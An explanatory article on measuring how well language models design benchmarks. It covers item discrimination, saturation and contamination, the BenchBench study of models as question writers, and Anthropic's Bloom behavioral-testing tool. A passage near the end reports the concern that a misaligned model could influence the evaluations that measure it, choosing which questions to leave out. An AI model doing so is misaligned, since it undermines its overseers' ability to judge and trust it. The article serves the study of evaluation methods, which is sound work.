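# Evaluating language models by how well they design benchmarks

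## Benchmarks, test items and how their quality is measured

A benchmark is a standardized test for artificial intelligence. Researchers give the same questions to several language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), score the answers by the same rule and rank the models by their scores. Benchmark results can affect the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) attributes part of a long slump in AI funding to poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987, and the recovery to a neural network's win in 2012 on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark.

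Since 2025, several studies have had language models write tests and scored the models on how good those tests are. Much of the vocabulary for describing a test's quality comes from psychometrics, the science of testing people.

### Items, keys and scoring

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The dataset is a collection of items, each a single question or task. In *BenchBench*, a study of models as test writers, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) store each item as a question, a reference answer and metadata such as format and intended difficulty. The reference answer, or answer key, is the answer the item's author declares correct, though it is sometimes wrong.

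Answer keys take different forms. In MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, the key is a letter. In SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, an item is a bug report and the program before the repair, and the key is a hidden set of software tests. A model passes the item if its repair passes every test.

An item's designer is the model that writes it, and an answerer is a model that attempts it. A panel is the set of answerers whose responses are used to evaluate an item.

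Either a verifier or a judge scores the answers. A verifier is a program that checks an answer mechanically, by comparing letters or numbers, testing whether two formulas are equivalent, or running code. A judge is a language model that reads the answer and grades it against a key or a rubric. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, describes current uses of both. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, relies on test suites. For HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 open-answer questions, a language model decides whether each answer matches the key.

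A verifier gives the same verdict every time, but it is only as accurate as the answer key or tests it uses. A judge can grade an essay, though Zheng and colleagues warn that judges are biased and sensitive to the wording of their instructions. They used verifiers wherever they could but still needed a judge for about 22% of responses.

### Saturation and contamination

One way benchmarks become less useful over time is saturation, when all the strong models score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. In an extreme case, *SvelteBench Visualization*, the results page for a small coding benchmark called SvelteBench, lists 31 models tied at 100%.

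Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set two conditions for saturation. The top models' scores must be statistically alike, and they must be close to the highest level anyone has observed. (If the scores are alike but low, the authors speak of stagnation, since better models may yet pull apart.) For the first condition they compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with its standard error, the amount by which such a gap would vary by luck:

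SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n )

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions, and n is the number of items. A gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors counts as no difference. By this kind of measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and keeping the test questions private made little difference.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, and the top five scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. With 0.98, 0.96 and 544 in the formula, the standard error is about 0.010, so the two-point gap is 1.94 standard errors, just too small to count as a real difference. Akhtar and colleagues replace n by its square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating their comparison, which makes the gap look smaller still. The same five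 models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, so saturation depends on the scoring rule as well as the items.

Benchmarks can also wear out through contamination, when items or their answers leak into the data on which developers train their models. A high score may then reflect memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a case in a human-checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems. OpenAI had one model question three others (one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) about the problems. All three could reproduce repairs or problem descriptions from memory. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's model recited details of the task and the official repair, including line numbers.

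Benchmarks therefore need constant upkeep. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its composite index of model ability in October, it dropped saturated and public questions from one component and rewrote ambiguous or incorrect ones. It also put most of the index's weight on tests with private questions or answers for the first time.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers intend it to measure. A benchmark can lack validity even when every answer in its key is correct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examines 1,000 items from bAbI, an older benchmark, that are supposed to test simple deduction (sheep are afraid of mice, Jessica is a sheep, what is Jessica afraid of?). It groups the items by which models tended to pass them, and the groups correspond to the animal in the answer key. The models' results seem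 to have differed partly because of a leaning towards "wolf" or "mouse" that had little to do with deduction.

A single item is also called valid, in a narrower sense, if it is clear and solvable and its answer key is correct. Famous benchmarks contain many invalid items. *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes an audit of MMLU that found errors in an estimated 6.49% of questions and flagged 57% of the virology questions. Scoring models only on the sound virology questions moved Llama-3.1-405B from 16th place to first.

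### Difficulty and discrimination

An item's difficulty is the share of the panel that fails it, though psychometricians usually use the term for the share that passes. Discrimination is how strongly success on the item correlates with success on the rest of the test. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) treats discrimination as the core function of a benchmark, because replacing a few low-discrimination items can change a ranking that relies on them.

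The usual measure is the corrected item-total correlation. For each model, take its score x on the item (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and its rest score t, which is its total on the benchmark minus its score on that item. Then correlate the two across the panel:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(t − t̄) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)² )

The bars mark averages over the models, and r ranges from −1 to 1. The "correction" is the subtraction, which keeps the item from being partly correlated with itself.

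Suppose five models, A to E, take a benchmark of twenty items. The table shows four of the items and each model's total on all twenty. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Difficulty | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | |
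| Discrimination | none | none | 0.87 | −0.88 | |

Everyone passes item 1 and everyone fails item 2. Neither item varies across the panel, so neither can correlate with anything. (Strictly the formula gives zero divided by zero, and by convention the discrimination is zero.)

Item 3 is a hard question that only the two best models get right. Subtracting each model's score on it from that model's total gives rest scores of 16, 13, 10, 7 and 4, with an average of 10. The numerator is 9 and the denominator is √(1.2 × 90), or about 10.4, so r is 0.87.

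The question in item 4 is how many prime numbers there are below 20. The answer is eight, but the item's author forgot that 2 is prime and entered seven as the key. Models A, B and C answer eight, and the verifier marks them wrong. Models D and E make the author's mistake and get the point. The rest scores are now 17, 14, 10, 6 and 3, the numerator is −11, the denominator is √(1.2 × 130), or about 12.5, and r is −0.88. With the correct key, r would be +0.88.

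Items 3 and 4 have the same difficulty, but one is hard because it is demanding and the other because it is broken. Failure rates alone don't show this difference, but discrimination does, and it also works on real data. In a sample of MMLU questions, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* finds one with a discrimination of 0.84 and others, which some strong models failed, with values near or below zero. The authors treat a value near or below zero as a reason to inspect the item. The answer key may be wrong, but the item may instead be ambiguous or test a skill that the rest of the benchmark barely covers.

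Item 2 may be a very good question that no current model can answer, or its answer key may be wrong and no model happens to give the same wrong answer. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations, so someone has to check the item itself.

This matters most among a benchmark's hardest items, because broken items are concentrated there. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not reliably solve, and reported material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it uses a different name. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken.

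Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measures how much difficulty this kind of flaw adds. In a benchmark of multi-step coding projects, units of work whose tests depend on an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable units without the flaw. Removing the affected tests left the overall ranking of models largely unchanged, so broken items make a benchmark look harder than it is but don't always spoil the ranking the way the virology questions did.

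Discrimination can also be a misleading measure of an item's quality. If an item is contaminated and only the strongest models have memorized the hidden function name, it will separate strong models from weak ones even though it is broken. A valid item may not discriminate at all, as item 1 shows. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) makes the general point that correct content alone does not make an item suitable for telling a given set of models apart.

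An item's discrimination also depends on the panel of models used to compute it. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) computed discrimination separately for weaker and stronger models and found that items with high values in the weaker group often had low values in the stronger one. The values agreed more closely when the models were split at random, so the disagreement came from the gap in strength. The paper concluded that discrimination may offer little useful signal for language models. That seems too pessimistic if the panel resembles the models being compared, but a value from last year's panel may well be out of date.

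With a small panel, an item can seem to separate strong models from weak ones by luck. Two of the five models passed item 3, and five models form ten possible pairs. If an item had nothing to do with ability and two models passed it by chance, they would be the top two one time in ten.

### Comparing two rankings

Researchers often want to know whether two benchmarks put the same models in the same order, for instance whether a new, cheap benchmark reproduces the ranking from an established one (the reference benchmark). A rank correlation expresses the agreement as a number from −1, for exactly reversed orders, to 1, for identical ones. The most common is Spearman's ρ. With n models and no ties,

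ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the reference benchmark ranks the models A, B, C, D, E and the new one ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models have moved by one place and C has stayed put, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Kendall's τ is instead the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, that is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The two measures give different numbers for the same rankings, so a τ of 0.6 in one study does not necessarily mean worse agreement than a ρ of 0.8 in another.

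Studies of models as test writers often compute such correlations over only six or ten models, which makes the result very imprecise. If two benchmarks rank six models identically and one model then drops from first place to last on one benchmark, ρ falls from 1 to 0.14. The same change lowers ρ to 0.45 with ten models and to 0.94 with a hundred.

By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.5 observed over ten models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be zero or very strong. Over six models, the interval is about −0.5 to 0.9.

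Even those intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that the models are independent. The ten answerers that Zheng and colleagues used on most of their tests come from six developers, with two models each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the makers of Qwen. Models from the same developer are likely to share training data and methods, and therefore to make the same mistakes.

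## What benchmark-design ability is and why it might deserve its own test

Zheng and colleagues describe benchmark design as more than writing questions. A designer has to choose which skills to test, control the difficulty and format of the items, anticipate how models will fail, and produce items that distinguish stronger models from weaker ones without favoring one family of models (usually those from one developer) or exploiting quirks of the scoring.

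Suppose someone asks a model to write a benchmark on calendar arithmetic. The model first has to decide whether to cover leap years, time zones or both. It might then write an item asking for the date 90 days after December 10, 1899, which is March 10, 1900. A tested model that counts a February 29 in 1900 will answer March 9, because years ending in 00 are leap years only if they divide by 400. A designer who chose 1900 for this reason has anticipated a mistake. Moving the question a century later makes it easier, since 2000 was a leap year and the every-fourth-year rule works. If the verifier accepts only "10 March 1900", models that write the month first will fail even if their date is correct. If one developer's models tend to write the day first, the item favors them.

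Zheng and colleagues sum this up by saying that a designer must know what is "informative to test" as well as what is correct. Information theory makes the phrase precise. Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a single item has to help decide which. Strong models pass item P 99% of the time and weak ones 95%. Strong models pass item Q 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. A pass on P raises the probability that the model is strong from 50% to 51%, and a pass on Q raises it to 80%. Failures count too, so the expected information from an item is

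I = H((s + w)/2) − (H(s) + H(w))/2, with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where s and w are the pass rates of strong and weak models. This comes to 0.011 bits for P and 0.278 for Q, about 26 times as much. Both items may have flawless answer keys. To prefer Q, a designer needs to know something about the answerers, which is why Zheng and colleagues call design a "meta-capability".

Their experiment covers only part of this definition. They give each designer a summary of the subject and quotas for topics, formats and difficulty levels, so they have largely decided which skills to test before the designer starts.

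### Answering, grading, generating and auditing

A model that answers "March 10" has solved the calendar item, but it hasn't shown that it would have thought to use 1900. Neither has a judge that marks "March 9" wrong, since it needs only the answer key to do that.

Researchers already measure grading separately. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool from the AI developer Anthropic that tests how models behave. They labeled 40 conversations by hand and compared the labels with the scores that 11 models gave. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels. In Anthropic's shorter announcement of the tool, GPT-5 reached 0.47 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. (The team had refined its instructions on the mistakes of Claude models, which probably helped them.)

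Researchers also use models to generate test items without scoring the models as designers. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) presents BenchMaker, a system in which a language model writes a benchmark from a description of what to test. The authors checked 80 of its items by hand and found six bad ones, three with wrong answer keys and three with no correct option. A model acting as judge flagged five items, only three of which were among those six. These figures describe the benchmark, but to test design ability, the authors would have had to give several models the same assignment and rank them by the results.

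Auditing starts from a finished benchmark, whoever wrote it. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, ran 11 models from four families on 15 well-known benchmarks and computed three measures for each benchmark. Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's τ between the benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field. The discriminability score is

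DS = (σ / s̄) · √q

where σ and s̄ are the standard deviation and mean of the models' scores, and q is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than two percentage points. The last measure, capability alignment, looks for inversions, cases where a larger model fails an item and a smaller model of the same family passes it:

CAD = e^(−12 × inversion rate)

An item with a wrong answer key, like the prime-number question that only the weaker models "passed", tends to produce inversions. SIQA, a benchmark of social reasoning, had an alignment score of 0.23, which corresponds to inversions in about 12% of comparisons. MATH-500 had a discriminability of only 0.16. AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, scored best overall, with 0.74 for discriminability and 0.85 for alignment. When Qian and colleagues used their measures to select the best 35% of the material, the smaller set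 ranked the models in almost the same order as the full benchmarks did (τ = 0.93 on average).

Two of these measures favour hard benchmarks, though. Dividing by the mean inflates discriminability when scores are low. Scores on ARC, a set of science questions, spanned 39 points and those on IFBench, a test of following instructions, only 21, yet discriminability was 0.31 for IFBench and 0.11 for ARC. Alignment has a similar problem, because an item that every model fails cannot produce an inversion, so a benchmark of unanswerable questions would have perfect alignment. AIME 2024 agreed less with its peers than any of the other 14 benchmarks did. Scoring designers with these formulas would partly reward them for making questions hard.

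Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, audited agreement between more than 50 benchmarks and released a software package and leaderboard for the purpose. They called it BenchBench, and it is unrelated to the later study by Zheng and colleagues. Their main finding is that the verdict depends on choices that researchers often make arbitrarily:

- **The reference benchmark.** The ranking from Alpaca v2 had a τ of 0.82 with one reference, Chatbot Arena, and 0.57 with another, MT-Bench, although both supposedly measure similar abilities.
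- **The models.** The τ between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models went into the comparison. Benchmarks that agreed over a wide range of models often disagreed about the best few.
- **The measure.** Pearson correlations of scores ran about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations of ranks, so a fixed threshold such as 0.8 is stricter for one than for the other.

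Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging several benchmarks to form a reference, sampling at least ten models at random, and comparing how well a new benchmark correlates with the reference to how well other benchmarks do. Together these steps cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

Audits like these can show that one benchmark is better than another, but they are a poor guide to who designs benchmarks well, because teams with different budgets and aims made the benchmarks. Once several models have done the same assignment, many of the same measures can be used to compare their design ability.

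### Where the idea came from

In 2023, Murty, Paradise and Sharma, in *Pseudointelligence*, argued that a claim about a model's intelligence means little unless it specifies the evaluator. They borrowed the idea from pseudorandomness in computer science. A coin toss is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but perhaps not for someone with sensors and a fast computer. Likewise, a model may look competent to one evaluator and not to another. For an evaluator e, a model g and a true ability μ (an ideal source of acceptable answers), they define

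dist = | Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ] |

If this distance is small, e cannot tell the model from the real thing, though a better evaluator might. (The full definition concerns the training procedures behind the model and the evaluator, and requires a small distance with high probability for every ability in a given class.) The paper is theoretical and does not rank models as evaluators. But it treats evaluators as varying in capability and needing their own resources, and it recommends that developers who spend more on models also spend more on evaluation.

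In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) went further, arguing that testing how well models pose problems is as important as testing how well they solve them. They cite a remark by Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. The analogy is loose because Einstein and Infeld meant unanswered scientific questions, whereas an exam question needs a known answer.

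Zhou and colleagues have a better argument from their own field, competitive programming, where a problem setter must write test data that every plausible wrong program fails. A program that always takes the option that looks best at the moment may pass a handful of small random tests and fail only on a case built to expose it. They conclude that setting a problem includes "all the challenges of solving a problem, and then more". This isn't strictly true, because a setter can pose a problem without being able to solve it. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors without being able to factor the product.

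### The case for a separate test

The argument for scoring models as designers has four premises:

1. Existing tests are wearing out, and models already help write the new ones.
2. Scores for answering do not reveal which models design well.
3. Researchers can score designs without an examiner more capable than the models involved.
4. Somebody would have a use for the score.

Zheng and colleagues provide evidence on the middle two premises. They found a rank correlation of only about 0.37 between designing benchmarks and answering questions, and they scored designers using the answers of a panel whose members need not be stronger than the designer. The other two premises depend on how people make and use tests.

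### How much of the work models already do

Some tests that developers use for safety decisions are now saturated. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card, which describes the abilities and risks of Claude Opus 4.6, that the model scored about 100% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, when given 30 tries at each task. The company wrote that it could no longer use its existing cybersecurity benchmarks to track progress.

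*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) has the broadest evidence on who writes the new tests. It surveys 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for language models between January 2022 and August 2026. The table compares the first eight months of each year.

| January–August | Papers | With material from a generative model | With scoring by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 | 14.5% | 0% |
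| 2023 | 376 | 28.5% | 13.6% |
| 2024 | 1,683 | 49.5% | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 3,284 | 53.1% | 35.5% |
| 2026 | 5,734 | 51.3% | 40.3% |

The share of papers with model-generated material has stayed near one half since 2024, but the number of such papers rose from about 830 to about 2,900 because the field grew so fast. Scoring by models kept spreading, while direct scoring by people fell from 9.8% of papers in 2024 to 4.7% in 2026.

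Wang counts any test content that a generative model helped produce, which may be far less than a complete item with an answer key, so these figures don't mean that models designed half of the tests. In Asuka-Bench, one of Wang's examples, a language model helps turn existing queries into specifications for 50 web-development tasks. In 2026, 79% of the papers also used material written by people or taken from real-world records. Wang's categories don't cover who chose the skills or set the difficulty.

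A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, assigned the labels. Wang sampled 100 papers and confirmed that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not measure the labels' accuracy. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong in each year, model scoring would still have grown since 2024 and the share of model-generated material would still be roughly half, but that share could have been rising or falling.

Bloom is a clearer case of a laboratory using models as designers. Anthropic built it because behavioral tests take a long time to develop and can then become obsolete. A researcher describes a behavior, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A model then works out how the behavior might appear, invents situations to provoke it, and plays the user in conversations with the model under test. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to produce tests of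 four behaviors, each with 100 conversations, and ran them on 16 models. Conceiving, refining and generating the tests took a few days.

For capability tests, the laboratories describe a more limited role, in which models help with existing tests. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluation and to analyze the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, also from February 2026, reports that a team used early versions of that model to "diagnose test results and evaluations".

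Models do only part of the work of creating benchmarks. They contribute content to about half of new tests, and at Anthropic they write whole safety scenarios. Even with Bloom, a researcher chooses the behavior to test and revises the setup after looking at sample conversations.

### Who would use a designer score

When a team uses a model to write its tests, the choice of model can change the results. Gupta and colleagues gave four models the same scenarios and had each one conduct conversations with versions of Claude, some of which had hidden instructions to display a quirk. For a quirk called "increasing pep", the instructed and ordinary versions differed by only one point when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, and by about six points with each of the other three models. A team that had chosen GPT-5 might have concluded that the instruction barely worked.

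The choice of model also affects what a test contains. When Gupta and colleagues had models write political questions, GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried.

These results do not establish a general ranking of designers. Claude Opus 4.1 was best at exposing the quirks, but it had also written the scenarios and judged the conversations, and the targets were from its own model family. The researchers had the impression that GPT-5 was better at simulating technical environments, such as those in coding tests. Zheng and colleagues also found that the order of designers changed from one subject to another. A team writing medical questions would therefore need a score for medicine, because an overall ranking might be misleading.

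A team could also have any good model write a benchmark and then audit the result, without scoring the model as a designer first. This is often the better option, since even a good designer can produce a bad benchmark. A designer score is more useful when the team has to choose among many possible designers, or when it cannot audit the benchmark properly because the models the benchmark is meant to test do not exist yet.

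*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that most of the card is "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". A designer score would help outside reviewers of developers' safety claims judge whether Claude is competent to do this, but it would not settle whether Claude can be trusted. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the systems that measure it, though the company considered this risk insignificant for Opus 4.6. A misaligned model with a high designer score would be more dangerous in this role than one with a low score, because it would know which questions to leave out.

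Developers might also train models to raise the score. Zhou and colleagues hope that models that can write good problems will help improve themselves. They also point out that faulty tests harm training, because a model learns to avoid a sound line of reasoning when a test wrongly rejects a correct program.

It is therefore plausible that measuring benchmark-design ability would be useful. The strongest support is Bloom's evidence that the choice of tester matters. A score for a particular kind of test would be more useful than a general score.

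### Is this just one more task?

Wang's survey found thousands of papers with tests for subjects ranging from law to finance. One reason to give benchmark design its own test is that mistakes in a benchmark spread further than most. Unlike a bad sonnet, a bad benchmark misleads everyone who relies on its results about every model tested on it.

That makes design important, but a separate test is worthwhile only if existing scores don't already predict the result. The correlation of 0.37 is weak evidence that they don't, because ordinary answering benchmarks can disagree about as much. Perlitz and colleagues compared seven general benchmarks and found that τ for a pair ranged from 0.36 to 0.87. A Spearman correlation of 0.37 corresponds to a τ of roughly 0.25, which is below that range. The word "meta-capability" can suggest a separate mental faculty, but design is worth measuring even without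 one if the work matters and a model's other scores predict it poorly.

### Who tests the test of test-makers?

A test of how well models write tests has an author too, and someone could demand a test of that author. Every benchmark has this problem, as Murty and colleagues make clear by tying any claim about ability to a particular evaluator. A designer score is likewise relative to a particular panel, verifier and judge. Researchers can report which ones they used, and others can repeat the measurement with different ones.

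The regress becomes a real problem if a model is the final judge of its own answers. Murty and colleagues consider an evaluator made directly from the model under test, which asks yes-or-no questions and accepts an answer if the model would have given the same one. If the model is consistent but wrong on 10% of questions, it passes its own test every time. A flawless answerer passes only 90% of the time, because the evaluator rejects its answers wherever the model is wrong. The distance between these pass rates is 0.1, which equals the model's error rate, but nobody can compute it without correct answers from outside the model. Murty and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-evaluation cannot support a claim of intelligence. In their framework, the model and the evaluator must learn from independent samples of the ability.

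In practice, researchers stop the regress by checking against something outside the models. They can run a program, look up a date, or plant a quirk in a model and see whether the test detects it. Bloom separated models instructed to show a quirk from ordinary ones for nine of ten quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. Zheng and colleagues had two people rate about 150 of the generated items on whether they were clear, solvable and had correct answer keys.

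Agreement among models is a weaker check, because their errors may not be independent. Wang cites experiments in which judges favored models trained on text from a related model. If the designer, panel and judge all treat 1900 as a leap year, they will agree on the wrong answer, March 9, and the calendar item will look sound.

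## Scoring designers by how a panel of models answers their questions

In BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues asked several language models to each write a set of exam questions on the same subject. They then had a panel of ten models answer the questions and scored each designer model on the results. A designer scores higher when strong models answer its questions correctly and weak ones do not, and lower when its questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

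### From seed benchmarks to graded answers

The study starts from four human-made benchmarks: CS-Bench (computer science), We-Math (mathematics with diagrams), MedXpertQA (medicine) and ToMBench (theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe). Zheng and colleagues condense each one into a domain card, a structured summary that lists topics and subtopics, typical terms and a few sample questions. The four subjects yield nine variants. For example, computer science comes in Chinese and English, and some medical variants prompt designers to use images.

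In the second stage, each designer receives the card and an order that sets the number of questions to write, with quotas for topic, format and difficulty. The five difficulty levels range from easy recall to multi-step reasoning that should take 90 to 120 seconds. The order also sets how many questions should be adversarial, meaning harder than usual but still precise. The formats include multiple choice with one or several correct options, short open answers, and structured answers such as numbered lists. A designer writes roughly 300 questions per variant, each with an answer key and a short explanation.

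Six models wrote questions for all nine variants: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, Llama 4 Maverick, Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote questions only for the English computer-science variant.

In the third stage, the panel answers the questions. Where verifiers can't score an answer, a judge grades it from 0 to 1. A judge also checks each question, using its wording, options, key and a few of the panel's answers, and labels it clean, badly posed, wrongly keyed or ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues call the questions that pass this filter the core set and the others broken.

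Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 survived, or 89%. The panel's graded answers to them number about 152,000, and the judge graded about 22% of those.

About 94% of single-answer multiple-choice questions made it into the core set, compared with 85% of open-ended questions and 76% of structured ones. Zheng and colleagues found that designers filled their format quotas differently, so a model that wrote more structured questions would have more broken items even if it wrote each format as well as the other designers did. The grading judge's instructions may add to this effect. The judge must label an item broken if it is uncertain about an answer, so a sound question can be labelled broken because it is too hard for the judge.

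### The designer–answerer matrix

For each variant, the results fit into a grid with one row per designer and one column per answerer. The entry for designer d and answerer a is the answerer's average score on that designer's surviving questions:

M(d, a) = (1/|C_d|) · Σ s(a, i), summed over the items i in C_d

Here C_d is the set of surviving questions by designer d, |C_d| is their number, and s(a, i) is the score of answerer a on question i. In the English computer-science variant, for example, the entry for the Claude answerer on Claude's questions is 0.79. Each row shows how the answerers rank on one designer's questions, and each column shows how one answerer scored on different designers' questions.

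Zheng and colleagues compute four groups of measures from the grid and the item records behind it:

- **Validity** is chiefly the share of broken items, along with checks that the designer kept to the requested format and language.
- **Diagnostic value** covers difficulty and discrimination, averaged over the surviving items that verifiers can score. It includes the share of items with negative discrimination, which ranged from 7.0% for GPT-5 mini to 12.3% for Qwen.
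- **Ranking preservation** is Kendall's τ between the order in which a designer's questions put the answerers and a reference order.
- **Interaction effects** are patterns that involve a particular pairing of designer and answerer, such as a model doing unusually well on questions from its own family.

Discrimination uses the answerers' overall scores on the designer's questions as the measure of ability. If the whole set rewarded terse replies, its items could score well on discrimination just by separating terse models from wordy ones. Ranking preservation guards against this because it uses a standard from outside the designer's questions. Zheng and colleagues report that ranking preservation varied sharply from one variant to another.

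### Who wrote the best questions

The table gives the published pooled figures for the six designers, followed by mean discrimination in three of the variants.

| Designer | Broken items | Mean discrimination | Computer science, Chinese | Computer science, English | Medicine, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 0.391 | 0.291 | 0.235 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 0.270 | 0.298 | 0.225 |
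| DeepSeek chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 0.277 | 0.173 | 0.128 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 0.366 | 0.209 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 0.346 | 0.183 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 0.434 | 0.242 | 0.222 |

GPT-5 mini has the fewest broken items and the highest discrimination overall. It ranks first or second among the six models in all three variants shown. The other models' ranks vary much more. Qwen comes last overall but first on computer science in Chinese. Llama comes first on computer science in English but last in Chinese, where 23.9% of its items were broken, compared with 6.4% in English.

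Those two variants cover the same subject, yet their rankings of the six designers have a rank correlation of only 0.09. The correlation between computer science in English and medicine with images is 0.77. Language may therefore matter more than subject here, although correlations over six designers are too imprecise to establish that.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one designer is better than another. With ten answerers, the standard error of a single item's discrimination is about 0.3. Averaging over 280 items reduces it to about 0.02 if the items' errors are independent, so two designers have to differ by about 0.05 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Llama's lead over GPT-5 mini in English computer science is only 0.007. Averaging over items also doesn't reduce the error from the choice of panel, since every item went to the same few models.

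The pooled figures are also puzzling, because Zheng and colleagues describe them as covering all variants, but the item counts are too low for that. They list 707 surviving questions for GPT-5 mini in the pooled ranking and 834 in the three separate variants above. The six pooled counts add up to 5,137, about a third of the core set. The results for individual variants are probably a safer guide than the pooled ranking.

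### Broken items and low discrimination

The main finding about question quality is that designers with more broken items also had lower discrimination, with a correlation of about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues measured discrimination after removing the broken items, so this relationship isn't true by definition. They think ambiguity and unreliable answer keys also affect questions that pass the filter, so many sets that look hard are "hard for the wrong reason".

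The mechanism is plausible, but the correlation is based on six points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.38. Most of the correlation comes from GPT-5 mini, which had few broken items and high discrimination. Recomputed from the published figures, the correlation is −0.15 without GPT-5 mini. It is −0.87 if only Gemini is left out, because Gemini also had few broken items but had low discrimination.

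The results for the separate variants are inconclusive. The same correlation is −0.54 for medicine with images and −0.56 for computer science in Chinese, but the second figure becomes 0.10 without Llama's 23.9%. For computer science in English, which has eight designers, the correlation is 0.04.

Evidence from existing benchmarks points the other way. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, had language models check questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing test questions. They also estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination with item response theory, which fits the equation

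P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the answerer's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. Questions with writing errors were harder, and they discriminated better than clean ones. Perhaps strong models are better at working out what a badly written question means. Many of the 19 rules concern minor faults, such as offering "none of the above" or listing numbers out of order, so this result doesn't contradict the idea that a wrong key ruins an item. But it does suggest that sloppy writing and low discrimination need not go together.

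In the medical variant with images, Doubao's questions were the hardest of the six designers' (the panel passed 77% of the time), but they also had the lowest discrimination and the largest share of broken items, 19.6%. In Chinese computer science, Qwen's questions were the hardest, with a pass rate of 80%, and they had the highest discrimination, with only 5.0% broken. The panel's failure rate on a designer's questions would not distinguish these two cases, which is a good reason to publish the share of broken items beside it, even if the general correlation is weak.

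### Do models do better on their own family's questions?

If a model writes questions that favor models from its own family, a benchmark it designs will be unfair. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by comparing each family's accuracy on questions from its own designer with its accuracy on questions from other designers. The gaps were "typically modest" when pooled over the variants. In the English computer-science variant, which has the most families, the gap ranged from +2.6 percentage points for GPT models to −9.1 for Claude.

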